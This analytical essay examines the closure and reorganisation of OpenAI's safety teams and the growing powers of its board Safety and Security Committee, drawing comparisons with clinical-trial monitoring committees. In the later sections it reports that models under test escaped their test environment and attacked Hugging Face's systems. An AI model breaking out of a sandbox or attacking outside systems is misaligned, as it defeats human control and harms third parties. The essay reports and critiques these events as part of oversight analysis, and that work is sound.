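Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until the following May. Superalignment had thus lost the only member with enough influence to win an argument about chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, and in either case, whether the company kept its promise depended on the team's standing with management.

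All of these sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs. Others feared losing vested equity, because OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements under which they could forfeit it for criticising the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Anonymous sources may have grudges, and Kahn had no budget figures to publish. But Leike made the same complaint publicly under his own name, and he had little apparent reason to invent it.

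### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

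Fortune (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that he believed they could change its culture and that he was counting on them.

News that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment came out the same day. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs within OpenAI. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote of "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make later models safe.

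That describes an approach to safety, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to close the team after only ten months when it had given the team four years. The departure of both leaders is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI could have replaced them if it had wanted to keep the team.

### What OpenAI had written down

Superalignment's closest equivalent to a public charter was OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, which named a goal, two leaders and a quantity of compute. It set no minimum team size, no procedure for replacing a leader, no schedule for progress reports and no conditions for closing the team early. OpenAI may have had more detailed internal documents, but nobody involved has pointed to one.

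Management could therefore end the team by reassigning its staff, and it did so before the public knew. No account of the closure mentions a board vote, an outside review or a notice period, and OpenAI had never promised any of them.

Refusing Superalignment compute probably did more damage than closing the team. As with Xytis and the BRAIN trial, whoever controls the money has little need to dissolve a safety body. OpenAI's executives could leave the team in place, with its name and its famous leaders, and decline to give it chips.

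The comparison with clinical trials shouldn't be taken much further. OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4o, in the same week that Leike and Sutskever resigned, but their team had no say over that release, and closing the team removed no formal obstacle. OpenAI lost research that it might need for later models, along with some senior people who were willing to argue with management.

A research team also shouldn't have to stay as fixed as a trial charter. OpenAI expected the team's priorities to "evolve substantially" as it learned more, and a company should be able to drop research that isn't working. But the research agenda needs this flexibility much more than the compute does. OpenAI could have stated a yearly amount of compute in July 2023 and let the team use it on whatever looked most promising.

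### Where Superalignment's people and research went

In June 2024, after the closure, OpenAI published two papers that listed Leike as an author. One was on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, and the other was on training a model to point out errors in computer code. Both fit the plan of July 2023, but the researchers must have done most of the work before the team closed, so the papers are weak evidence of what OpenAI supported afterwards.

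Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. Those who had left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Kokotajlo saw no coordinated walkout and thought people were "individually giving up". He also said some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

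Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and had resigned in April, before the closure, so he was relying partly on friends who still worked there. His count also includes people outside Superalignment, but OpenAI did not offer Goldman a different number, only a general statement of pride in its safety record. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, and continued the same line of research there.

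### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, whose task Fortune (2024) described as thinking about policies to help both the company and society prepare for AGI. He had previously led OpenAI's policy research. His teams had also started the programme in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before release, and had led the writing of OpenAI's first system cards, which report a model's risks and test results. This work was closer to product launches than Superalignment's, but the teams only advised.

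On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he would leave two days later. He gave three reasons in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* and said they were hard to rank. He wanted to work on issues that affect the whole industry and to publish more freely than OpenAI's review of employees' writing allowed. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, than an employee of an AI company can be. Finally, he had done much of what he came to do, having already told the executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do and where the gaps were.

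Brundage's departure was much milder than Leike's. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work and said the company had offered to support his next project with funding and early access to models. His best-known line was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He added that a company can be unready now and still be on track to be ready in time.

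In the same post, Brundage announced that the team was ending. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the company distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment. He didn't say whether OpenAI had considered keeping AGI Readiness under another leader, or whether it decided to close the team before or after he decided to leave.

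Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, later gave a less favorable account of the "reassignment". She testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, members of the dissolved team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left.

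Musk's lawyers had chosen her as a witness, and the news report of her testimony wrongly dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024. But she had told colleagues much the same when she resigned, long before the trial. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the advisory jury found for OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. That outcome is weak evidence of how well OpenAI treated this team.

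Like a monitoring committee, AGI Readiness existed partly to tell the people in charge things they might not want to hear. However, a trial committee keeps records that a regulator can request after the trial. Brundage's advice to the board is not public, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI closed the gaps he described.

### Mission Alignment was not a technical alignment team

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. The name is misleading because "alignment" in AI research usually means the technical problem that Superalignment worked on, and some coverage treated the new team as doing the same kind of work. For example, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) linked the team's purpose to the company's AI models.

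According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the newsletter report that broke the story, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix reports that the team helped explain that mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and was also supposed to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. This work goes beyond public relations, and somebody at OpenAI probably ought to do it, but it is not research into how to make an AI system behave. Nobody has described the team as testing models or approving releases.

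In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams (Data Phoenix says six or seven). OpenAI apparently gave no public notice beforehand. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", a job studying how the world will change. He had left OpenAI by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

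The AGI Readiness projects that Brundage handed to Achiam lost their first team in October 2024 and their second by February 2026. Achiam himself had left by August. Some of the projects may be going well elsewhere in the company, but these changes make it very hard for an outsider to find out whether anyone is still working on them.

### A lost place or a better one?

The harsher view of these closures is that long-term safety work lost its protected place at OpenAI. Salib (2024), a law professor, argued this in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, within days of the end of Superalignment. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete and that Leike and Sutskever were defending a redundant department, because both men could easily have moved to prestigious jobs making AI more capable. He also rejected an honest change of mind about the danger as an explanation, because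 ten months was far too short a time to justify closing a team set up to prevent a catastrophe.

The argument is good for Leike but weaker for Sutskever, who had voted to fire the chief executive and might have had to leave regardless of his views on safety. Salib also did not address a less sinister possibility, that OpenAI still took the danger seriously but thought a separate team was the wrong way to deal with it.

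Altman and Brockman said more or less this, and the argument has some merit. Researchers can't test a safeguard on a model they can't access, and some problems appear only when people use a new model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found failures that its existing tests had missed in an internal model built for long tasks. It paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. People who work alongside the model's developers are well placed to do this.

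*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as part of the change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported a month later that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes.

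Working closer to the models is a questionable reason for closing Superalignment, though, because the team's research already involved real systems. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that the team could "use today’s models to study many of these problems empirically", and the team's main complaint was that it couldn't get enough chips to run its experiments. OpenAI could have supported more empirical safety research by approving the team's requests for chips.

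Long-term research can also help with current models. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots came from researchers who were mainly worried about AGI. Leike co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots useful. A company that keeps only the work its next model needs may run out of methods to apply within a few years.

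Both views can be true, since a company can seat its safety researchers next to its model builders and also stop guaranteeing them a budget. For Superalignment, the evidence favours the harsher view, mainly because OpenAI began refusing the team compute months before anyone there publicly argued for tighter integration. AGI Readiness is a mixed case, since its economists kept a clear place in the company, but its adviser to the board left and at least one colleague could not continue her work. Mission Alignment is poor evidence for either view because it did no safety research that OpenAI could have protected or moved.

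The most useful missing fact is how much compute OpenAI's alignment researchers received, across all its teams, after May 2024. If the amount rose, Altman and Brockman were largely right about the reorganisation, and the company went on to fix the problem Leike complained about.

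## OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Preparedness team resembled a trial's monitoring committee more than OpenAI's other three teams did. Its staff tested new models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, then reported the results and their recommendations to the people who decided on release. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. The newspaper and the company agree on most of what happened and differ mainly on whether it counts as disbanding the team.

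### What the team was for

OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, with the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry as its head. The team was to assess and guard against catastrophic risks from advanced models, and write a policy for handling them. OpenAI (2023) published that policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a "beta" version in December.

In its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI committed to having a dedicated Preparedness team. The team's many duties included testing models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. The team had to test before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled, and keep the results on a scorecard.

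Preparedness also had to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks outside the four areas, and argue for adding them to the framework. It had to forecast when risks would rise, check that the definitions of each risk level still made sense, and run safety drills. It would report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, it could ask the advisory group for an urgent review.

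A monthly report to the board is a decent safeguard on paper, but the company's leaders could change how often it was due and make decisions without waiting for the advisory group. OpenAI wrote more rules for the advisory group than for the team. Leadership appointed the group's members in consultation with the board, and membership rotated yearly. The framework had no rule on who could appoint or remove the head of Preparedness, how many people the team needed, or what would happen if OpenAI closed it.

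### Three heads in 33 months

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations | Self-described "intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Unclear | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, previously at Anthropic | Work on AI that improves itself, at OpenAI |

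None of the three lasted a year, and for about a third of the period it is unclear whether anyone had the job.

OpenAI did not publicly announce the first two departures. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the company moved Mądry days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety concerns. A former senior employee found the move particularly alarming because, at one point, Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Candela's departure became public about three weeks after it happened, when he mentioned his new job on LinkedIn.

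An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some handling capabilities, some evaluations and some safeguards. All governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. So OpenAI had described Preparedness as dispersed by April 2025, more than a year before the Financial Times story, but hardly anyone called that a disbandment. Hiring Scandinaro in February 2026 at least made one person responsible for the whole subject again.

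### July and August 2026

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined the company in 2021 and taken the post in 2024, and his work included the preparedness evaluations. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo about the safety teams' move under Mia Glaese, according to Stan. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group had a one-year term, so it is unclear whether she still held that post.

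Later that month OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, according to the Financial Times. In early August it slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability.

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that more powerful technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." The company also gave a rather different reason, describing the change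 as "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock market listing.

On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety".

Two outlets that had repeated the original story responded differently to the denial. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said, without giving a source, that it understood Scandinaro's exit as head was the only change to the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added the denial at the top, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and left the rest of the article unchanged. It noted that the Financial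 Times had not withdrawn its report.

In a clinical trial, one would ask what results the people making the change had seen. OpenAI's managers had seen a serious safety failure by the end of July, and they may also have seen early results on the next model's hacking ability. A drug company that reorganised its monitoring committee just after a bad safety report would look terrible, but a serious failure can also be a good reason to reorganise, especially when the existing team was supposed to anticipate such failures.

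### What nobody disputes

OpenAI has assigned cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement to different leaders, who report to Jain. Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness but still works at the company. The testing continues, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

The Financial Times and Engadget disagree about which teams the subject leaders and their staff belong to. The Financial Times places them in other teams, while Engadget describes the Preparedness team as continuing as before without its head. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both accounts because, after the denial, it lists some leaders and their boss without saying that any of them are in Preparedness.

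### Does the team still exist?

OpenAI can be right that the team's work continues and still have disbanded the team, because the work can be done elsewhere.

Sharing a boss doesn't make the subject leaders a team either. Jain is responsible for safety work in general, so by that standard everyone under her would be on the Preparedness team.

The team would exist in any useful sense only if some people belonged to it, not just to a cybersecurity or biology group, and did something together, such as agree on an overall judgement of a model's risk. Somebody would also need the authority to call them together and set their priorities, although a temporary vacancy in that job would not end the team. The same is true of a monitoring committee. A cardiologist, an infectious disease specialist and a statistician who each send the sponsor a separate note and never meet are not a committee, even if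 their advice is good.

If the only change was Scandinaro's move, OpenAI reconstituted the team rather than disbanding it. OpenAI did disband the team if the staff now belong to separate groups with no joint task, even if its name remains on the organisation chart. OpenAI may also never have really reassembled the team after dispersing its work in 2025, in which case the Financial Times may have been right about the split but wrong about the date.

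The public evidence slightly favours the view that the team was disbanded. OpenAI had good reason in August to name the person now running Preparedness, but it named only someone with a much wider job. Still, the flat, on-the-record denial deserves some weight against a report from anonymous sources, and the name may be missing because press statements are usually short. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the team's size and the name of its head, but it does not appear to have done so by December 2026.

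### What happens to the team's duties

OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework in April 2025, so the old text was no longer in force when the team reportedly ended. The 2023 version is still the clearest list of Preparedness's duties, some of which are much easier to divide by subject than others.

| Duty in the 2023 framework | Could subject leaders take it over separately? |
|---|---|
| Test models and update the scorecard | Yes, each for their own subject |
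| Check the definitions of the risk levels | Yes |
| Forecast rising risks | Mostly, though risks that combine subjects could fall between leaders |
| Request an urgent review | Yes, if OpenAI has told them they can |
| Look for unknown unknowns | No, because a new kind of risk belongs to none of the existing subjects |
| Write one monthly report on all of it | No, somebody has to combine the parts |

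The three subjects in OpenAI's August statement match the three categories it chose to track in the 2025 framework. This leaves nobody publicly responsible for risks outside those categories. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may have taken on that responsibility, but outsiders cannot tell.

The 2023 framework included a procedure for changing its own text. Whoever wanted a change had to submit the new wording, and the evidence for and against it, to the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders would then decide, and the board could reverse their decision. Nothing in the procedure clearly required OpenAI to use it before reassigning the team's staff, since that would not change the text. The company could therefore remove everyone who performed one of the team's duties without the formal review it would need to reword that duty.

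Under the 2023 framework, Preparedness was to consult several other teams, including Superalignment, about safeguards. OpenAI closed Superalignment five months later, but its published framework continued to name the team until the April 2025 revision.

A better framework would name who takes over each duty before a unit closes, or treat the closure as a change to the framework. Trial charters are little help here, because FDA's 2006 guidance also has no procedure for dividing a committee.

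### One team or several

There is a reasonable case for dividing the work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether it can break into a company's network, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted specialists for each category. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten. The team's members may also be too far from the engineers to know how a model behaves. The failures found through internal use of OpenAI's long-running model support this view.

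OpenAI also slowed its next model in August, after the team had reportedly gone. This suggests that the company could still act on a dangerous test result, but the team may have designed the tests and done much of the work before the end of July. The decision is therefore at best modest evidence that the new structure works.

The main argument for a single team is that it makes clear who is responsible. The Next Web notes that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could previously point to a named team in charge of judging catastrophic risk. If that judgement is now divided among several people in the groups building the product, each can truthfully say that assessing the overall risk was someone else's job. They may also find it harder to argue against a release that their closest colleagues have spent months preparing.

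OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its risk categories were "likely to interact with each other". A model that is fairly good at both hacking and working alone might be more dangerous than one would judge from either score. If separate groups assessed the two abilities, each could correctly report an acceptable score and still miss the combined risk.

But having a named team did not guarantee clear responsibility. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", let alone who was working on it. Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for products, a complaint that would apply however many safety teams the company had. He had said much the same when he left in 2024.

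On balance, OpenAI could reasonably divide the testing, but it should have kept a small central group to combine the results and look for new risks. This would cost very little by OpenAI's standards, and the specialists could still sit with the engineers. OpenAI may well have a similar group already, but it would be odd for the company not to say so.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was therefore well placed to compare the test results with what the company did next.

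Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its inevitable failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said they could not be careful enough while the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

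OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it shelved the planned launch of a model after it failed the company's safety tests, which is some evidence for the last claim.

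Robinson's proposed remedy is relevant to the Preparedness dispute, although the news reports of his essay do not mention the dispute and he complained more about culture than structure. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A separate team that checks the developers' work is one such layer. Moving its members in with the developers may improve the tests, but it leaves fewer people who can catch a mistake that the developers and testers make together.

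## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

While OpenAI was closing or reorganising its safety teams, it gave more power to a committee of its board. When the board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the chief executive was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. It can now halt a release, and since October 2025 OpenAI has had to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

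| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Chief executive a member? | Yes | No | No |
| Main power | Recommend measures to the full board | Delay a release, together with the full board | Require safeguards or halt a release |
| Who could change the rules | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California |
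| What prompted the change | A new model in training, and probably the resignations that month | The committee's own 90-day review | Two states' review of OpenAI's restructuring |

### May 2024: Altman on the committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May, eleven days after news broke that it had dissolved Superalignment. OpenAI did not mention the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, though they probably influenced the decision to form the committee. It said that it had recently begun training its next frontier model and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". This was good timing by the standards of a clinical trial, because nobody could yet have seen the finished model's test results.

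Four directors led the committee: Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were the chief scientist and the heads of Preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI appointed him to its board.

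The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. A trial monitoring committee also only makes recommendations, but its members are outsiders. Altman, who sat on OpenAI's committee, could help write a recommendation, vote on it as a director and then carry it out as chief executive.

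The board could change the committee's members or duties at any time and had not publicly promised to keep the committee going after the 90 days. Two of the employee members, Mądry and Schulman, had left their posts by August.

### September 2024: a say over releases

The board set out new powers for the committee in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. Altman was no longer a member, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Taylor and the employees left too, so its members were now Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Executives would brief them on the safety tests of major models. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

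OpenAI presented this as a result of the 90-day review, which means a committee that included Altman had recommended a version without him. Senators had also been asking him about safety since July, which gave the company an obvious reason to want a more independent committee.

The change made releases harder, so it resembles a trial amendment that protects patients, and there is less need here to ask what test results the directors had seen.

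Altman kept some influence because he remained on the full board, which shared the power to delay. The new rules were also easy to reverse. The board had adopted them by "unanimous written consent", which lets directors act without a meeting if all of them sign, but a simple majority at a later meeting could normally have withdrawn them, and OpenAI would not have had to tell anyone.

### October 2025: commitments to two states

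OpenAI started as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after hearing that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and run charitable projects in areas like health care and education. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in late October the two attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go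 ahead with conditions.

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit.

California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025), and Delaware's are largely the same. Under the memorandum, the committee keeps the authority it received in September 2024, and OpenAI must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It can therefore block a model that passes every test in OpenAI's safety framework. Trial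 committees have similar discretion under their stopping guidelines.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

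The committee's power to halt releases clearly became harder to take away in 2025, but it's hard to tell how much of that power was new. The memorandum describes it as one the committee "has and will continue to have", but in September 2024 OpenAI had described only a power to delay releases, shared with the full board. Either the committee gained authority in between or OpenAI's first description understated it. The 2024 resolution would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

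The nonprofit as a whole lost power in the restructuring. It previously controlled the management of the entire business, but now has a veto only over safety and security, along with its power over the company's board. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, called this "a significant downgrade", though much better than the December 2024 plan.

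### Which changes need notice

The memorandum treats different changes very differently.

| Change | What California requires |
|---|---|
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice to the attorney general, with no minimum period |
| A material amendment to the contract behind the approval right | A copy to the attorney general "promptly" |
| A change of control of the company, a new mission for it, or weaker special shares for the nonprofit | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees |
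| A new chair | No notice, but the new chair can't be a director of the company |
| Other new members | Nothing |
| Ending the memorandum | Written consent from both OpenAI and the attorney general |

The 21-day rule covers the committee's powers only indirectly, when a change to the nonprofit's shares or to control of the company would also affect the committee. OpenAI could apparently cut the committee's authority directly with a day's notice.

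The memorandum requires notice of changes but does not let the attorney general veto them, although the state can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California could argue there that OpenAI may not remove the committee's power to halt releases, even with notice, because it agreed that the committee "will continue to have" that power. OpenAI could answer that a duty to announce changes would be pointless if it could not make any. California probably has the better case on halting releases, because the memorandum specifically protects that power, while OpenAI probably has the better case on powers that appear only in the unpublished resolution.

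The membership has much less protection. California required Kolter to be chair only at the moment the restructuring took effect, and Delaware described him as the chair "initially". The nonprofit's board could have replaced him the next day. It could also fill the other seats with more compliant directors without changing the committee's formal powers. Delaware's attorney general is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing the chair but probably not an ordinary member.

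Even so, the committee's written powers are better protected than the charters of most trial monitoring committees, since FDA doesn't ask for notice of charter amendments in its guidance. OpenAI has to report changes in the committee's powers to a public official who can sue, and it can't cancel that duty on its own.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, quoted in a report on OpenAI's first year under the new structure (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee had asked for information before its final review, and waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

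Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee in a case where OpenAI had good reason to show that its safety oversight worked. In the quoted testimony, he doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A two-day delay to finish a test is routine, but a two-month delay in a race with competitors would show real authority. The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything hard for the company to accept.

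It is also unclear whether either request came after October 2025. If both came earlier, the committee was already getting what it asked for when the board could still have abolished it without telling anyone, and the commitments to the states protected a practice that already worked.

Still, two requests and two delays is a better record than Superalignment had when it asked for chips.

### The Hugging Face incident

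OpenAI took about a week to realise that models it was testing were responsible for breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. It later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. OpenAI's staff had noticed strange behaviour in May. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", and on 7 July they resumed testing after repairing a server. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these problems or asked its opinion.

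The committee probably had the authority to intervene. The attorneys general described it as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", and it can require safeguards short of halting a release. But Kolter's account suggests that it mostly acts at a final review before launch, and the models in this incident were still in testing. A committee that waits for that review would learn of such a failure only after it happened.

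Kolter, the committee's chair, is entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but if employees don't tell the directors about a problem, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell him. Drug sponsors, by contrast, must report serious unexpected reactions to FDA whether or not their own directors have heard of them. A similar rule at OpenAI, requiring staff to notify the committee within a day or two whenever a model gets out of a test environment, would take little effort and would make the existing powers much more useful.

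### No known staff, shared directors and unpublished rules

Not For Private Gain's 2026 report is the most detailed public assessment of the committee. Lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed it. They criticize the restructuring, but they rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases and praised the delays Kolter described. They complain mainly about staff, overlapping boards and secrecy.

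They found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money and run its operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

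The committee may have advisers OpenAI has never announced, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that it has no help. It can also borrow the company's employees. Under the 2025 commitments, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what it reasonably needs. But the services agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't see what the committee has asked for or received. Borrowed employees have careers at the company, which can move them to other work when it reorganises. Two or three analysts on the nonprofit's own payroll would give the committee more lasting support.

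The overlap between the boards affects how permanent the committee's powers are, because its approval right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Every nonprofit director except Kolter was also a director of the company when the report came out. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had added two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, and put both on the company's board too. A trial's sponsor and monitoring committee can normally each refuse to amend the charter, but at OpenAI nearly the same people would be deciding for both parties. The attorneys general are the only separate party, so the duty to notify them is more important than it looks.

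Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to publish the contract and the September 2024 resolution, which it had already requested in November 2025. The public has seen only short extracts, and OpenAI has not said what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. If OpenAI adopted a narrower definition, the committee could lose much of its work without any change to its written authority, and outsiders would have no earlier text to compare it with. California is better placed to notice because OpenAI must send it the contract.

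OpenAI has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this private, since the contract may describe security procedures that would help an attacker. That risk justifies blacking out a few paragraphs, but not withholding a general description of the committee's duties.

The report recommends that OpenAI confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after its planned stock market listing. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its special shares, and under the memorandum, its own board decides whether to give them up. California would get at least 21 days' notice of a change of control.

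### The second director and the annual report

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until about 28 October 2026, to have a second nonprofit director who was not on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on testing AI models.

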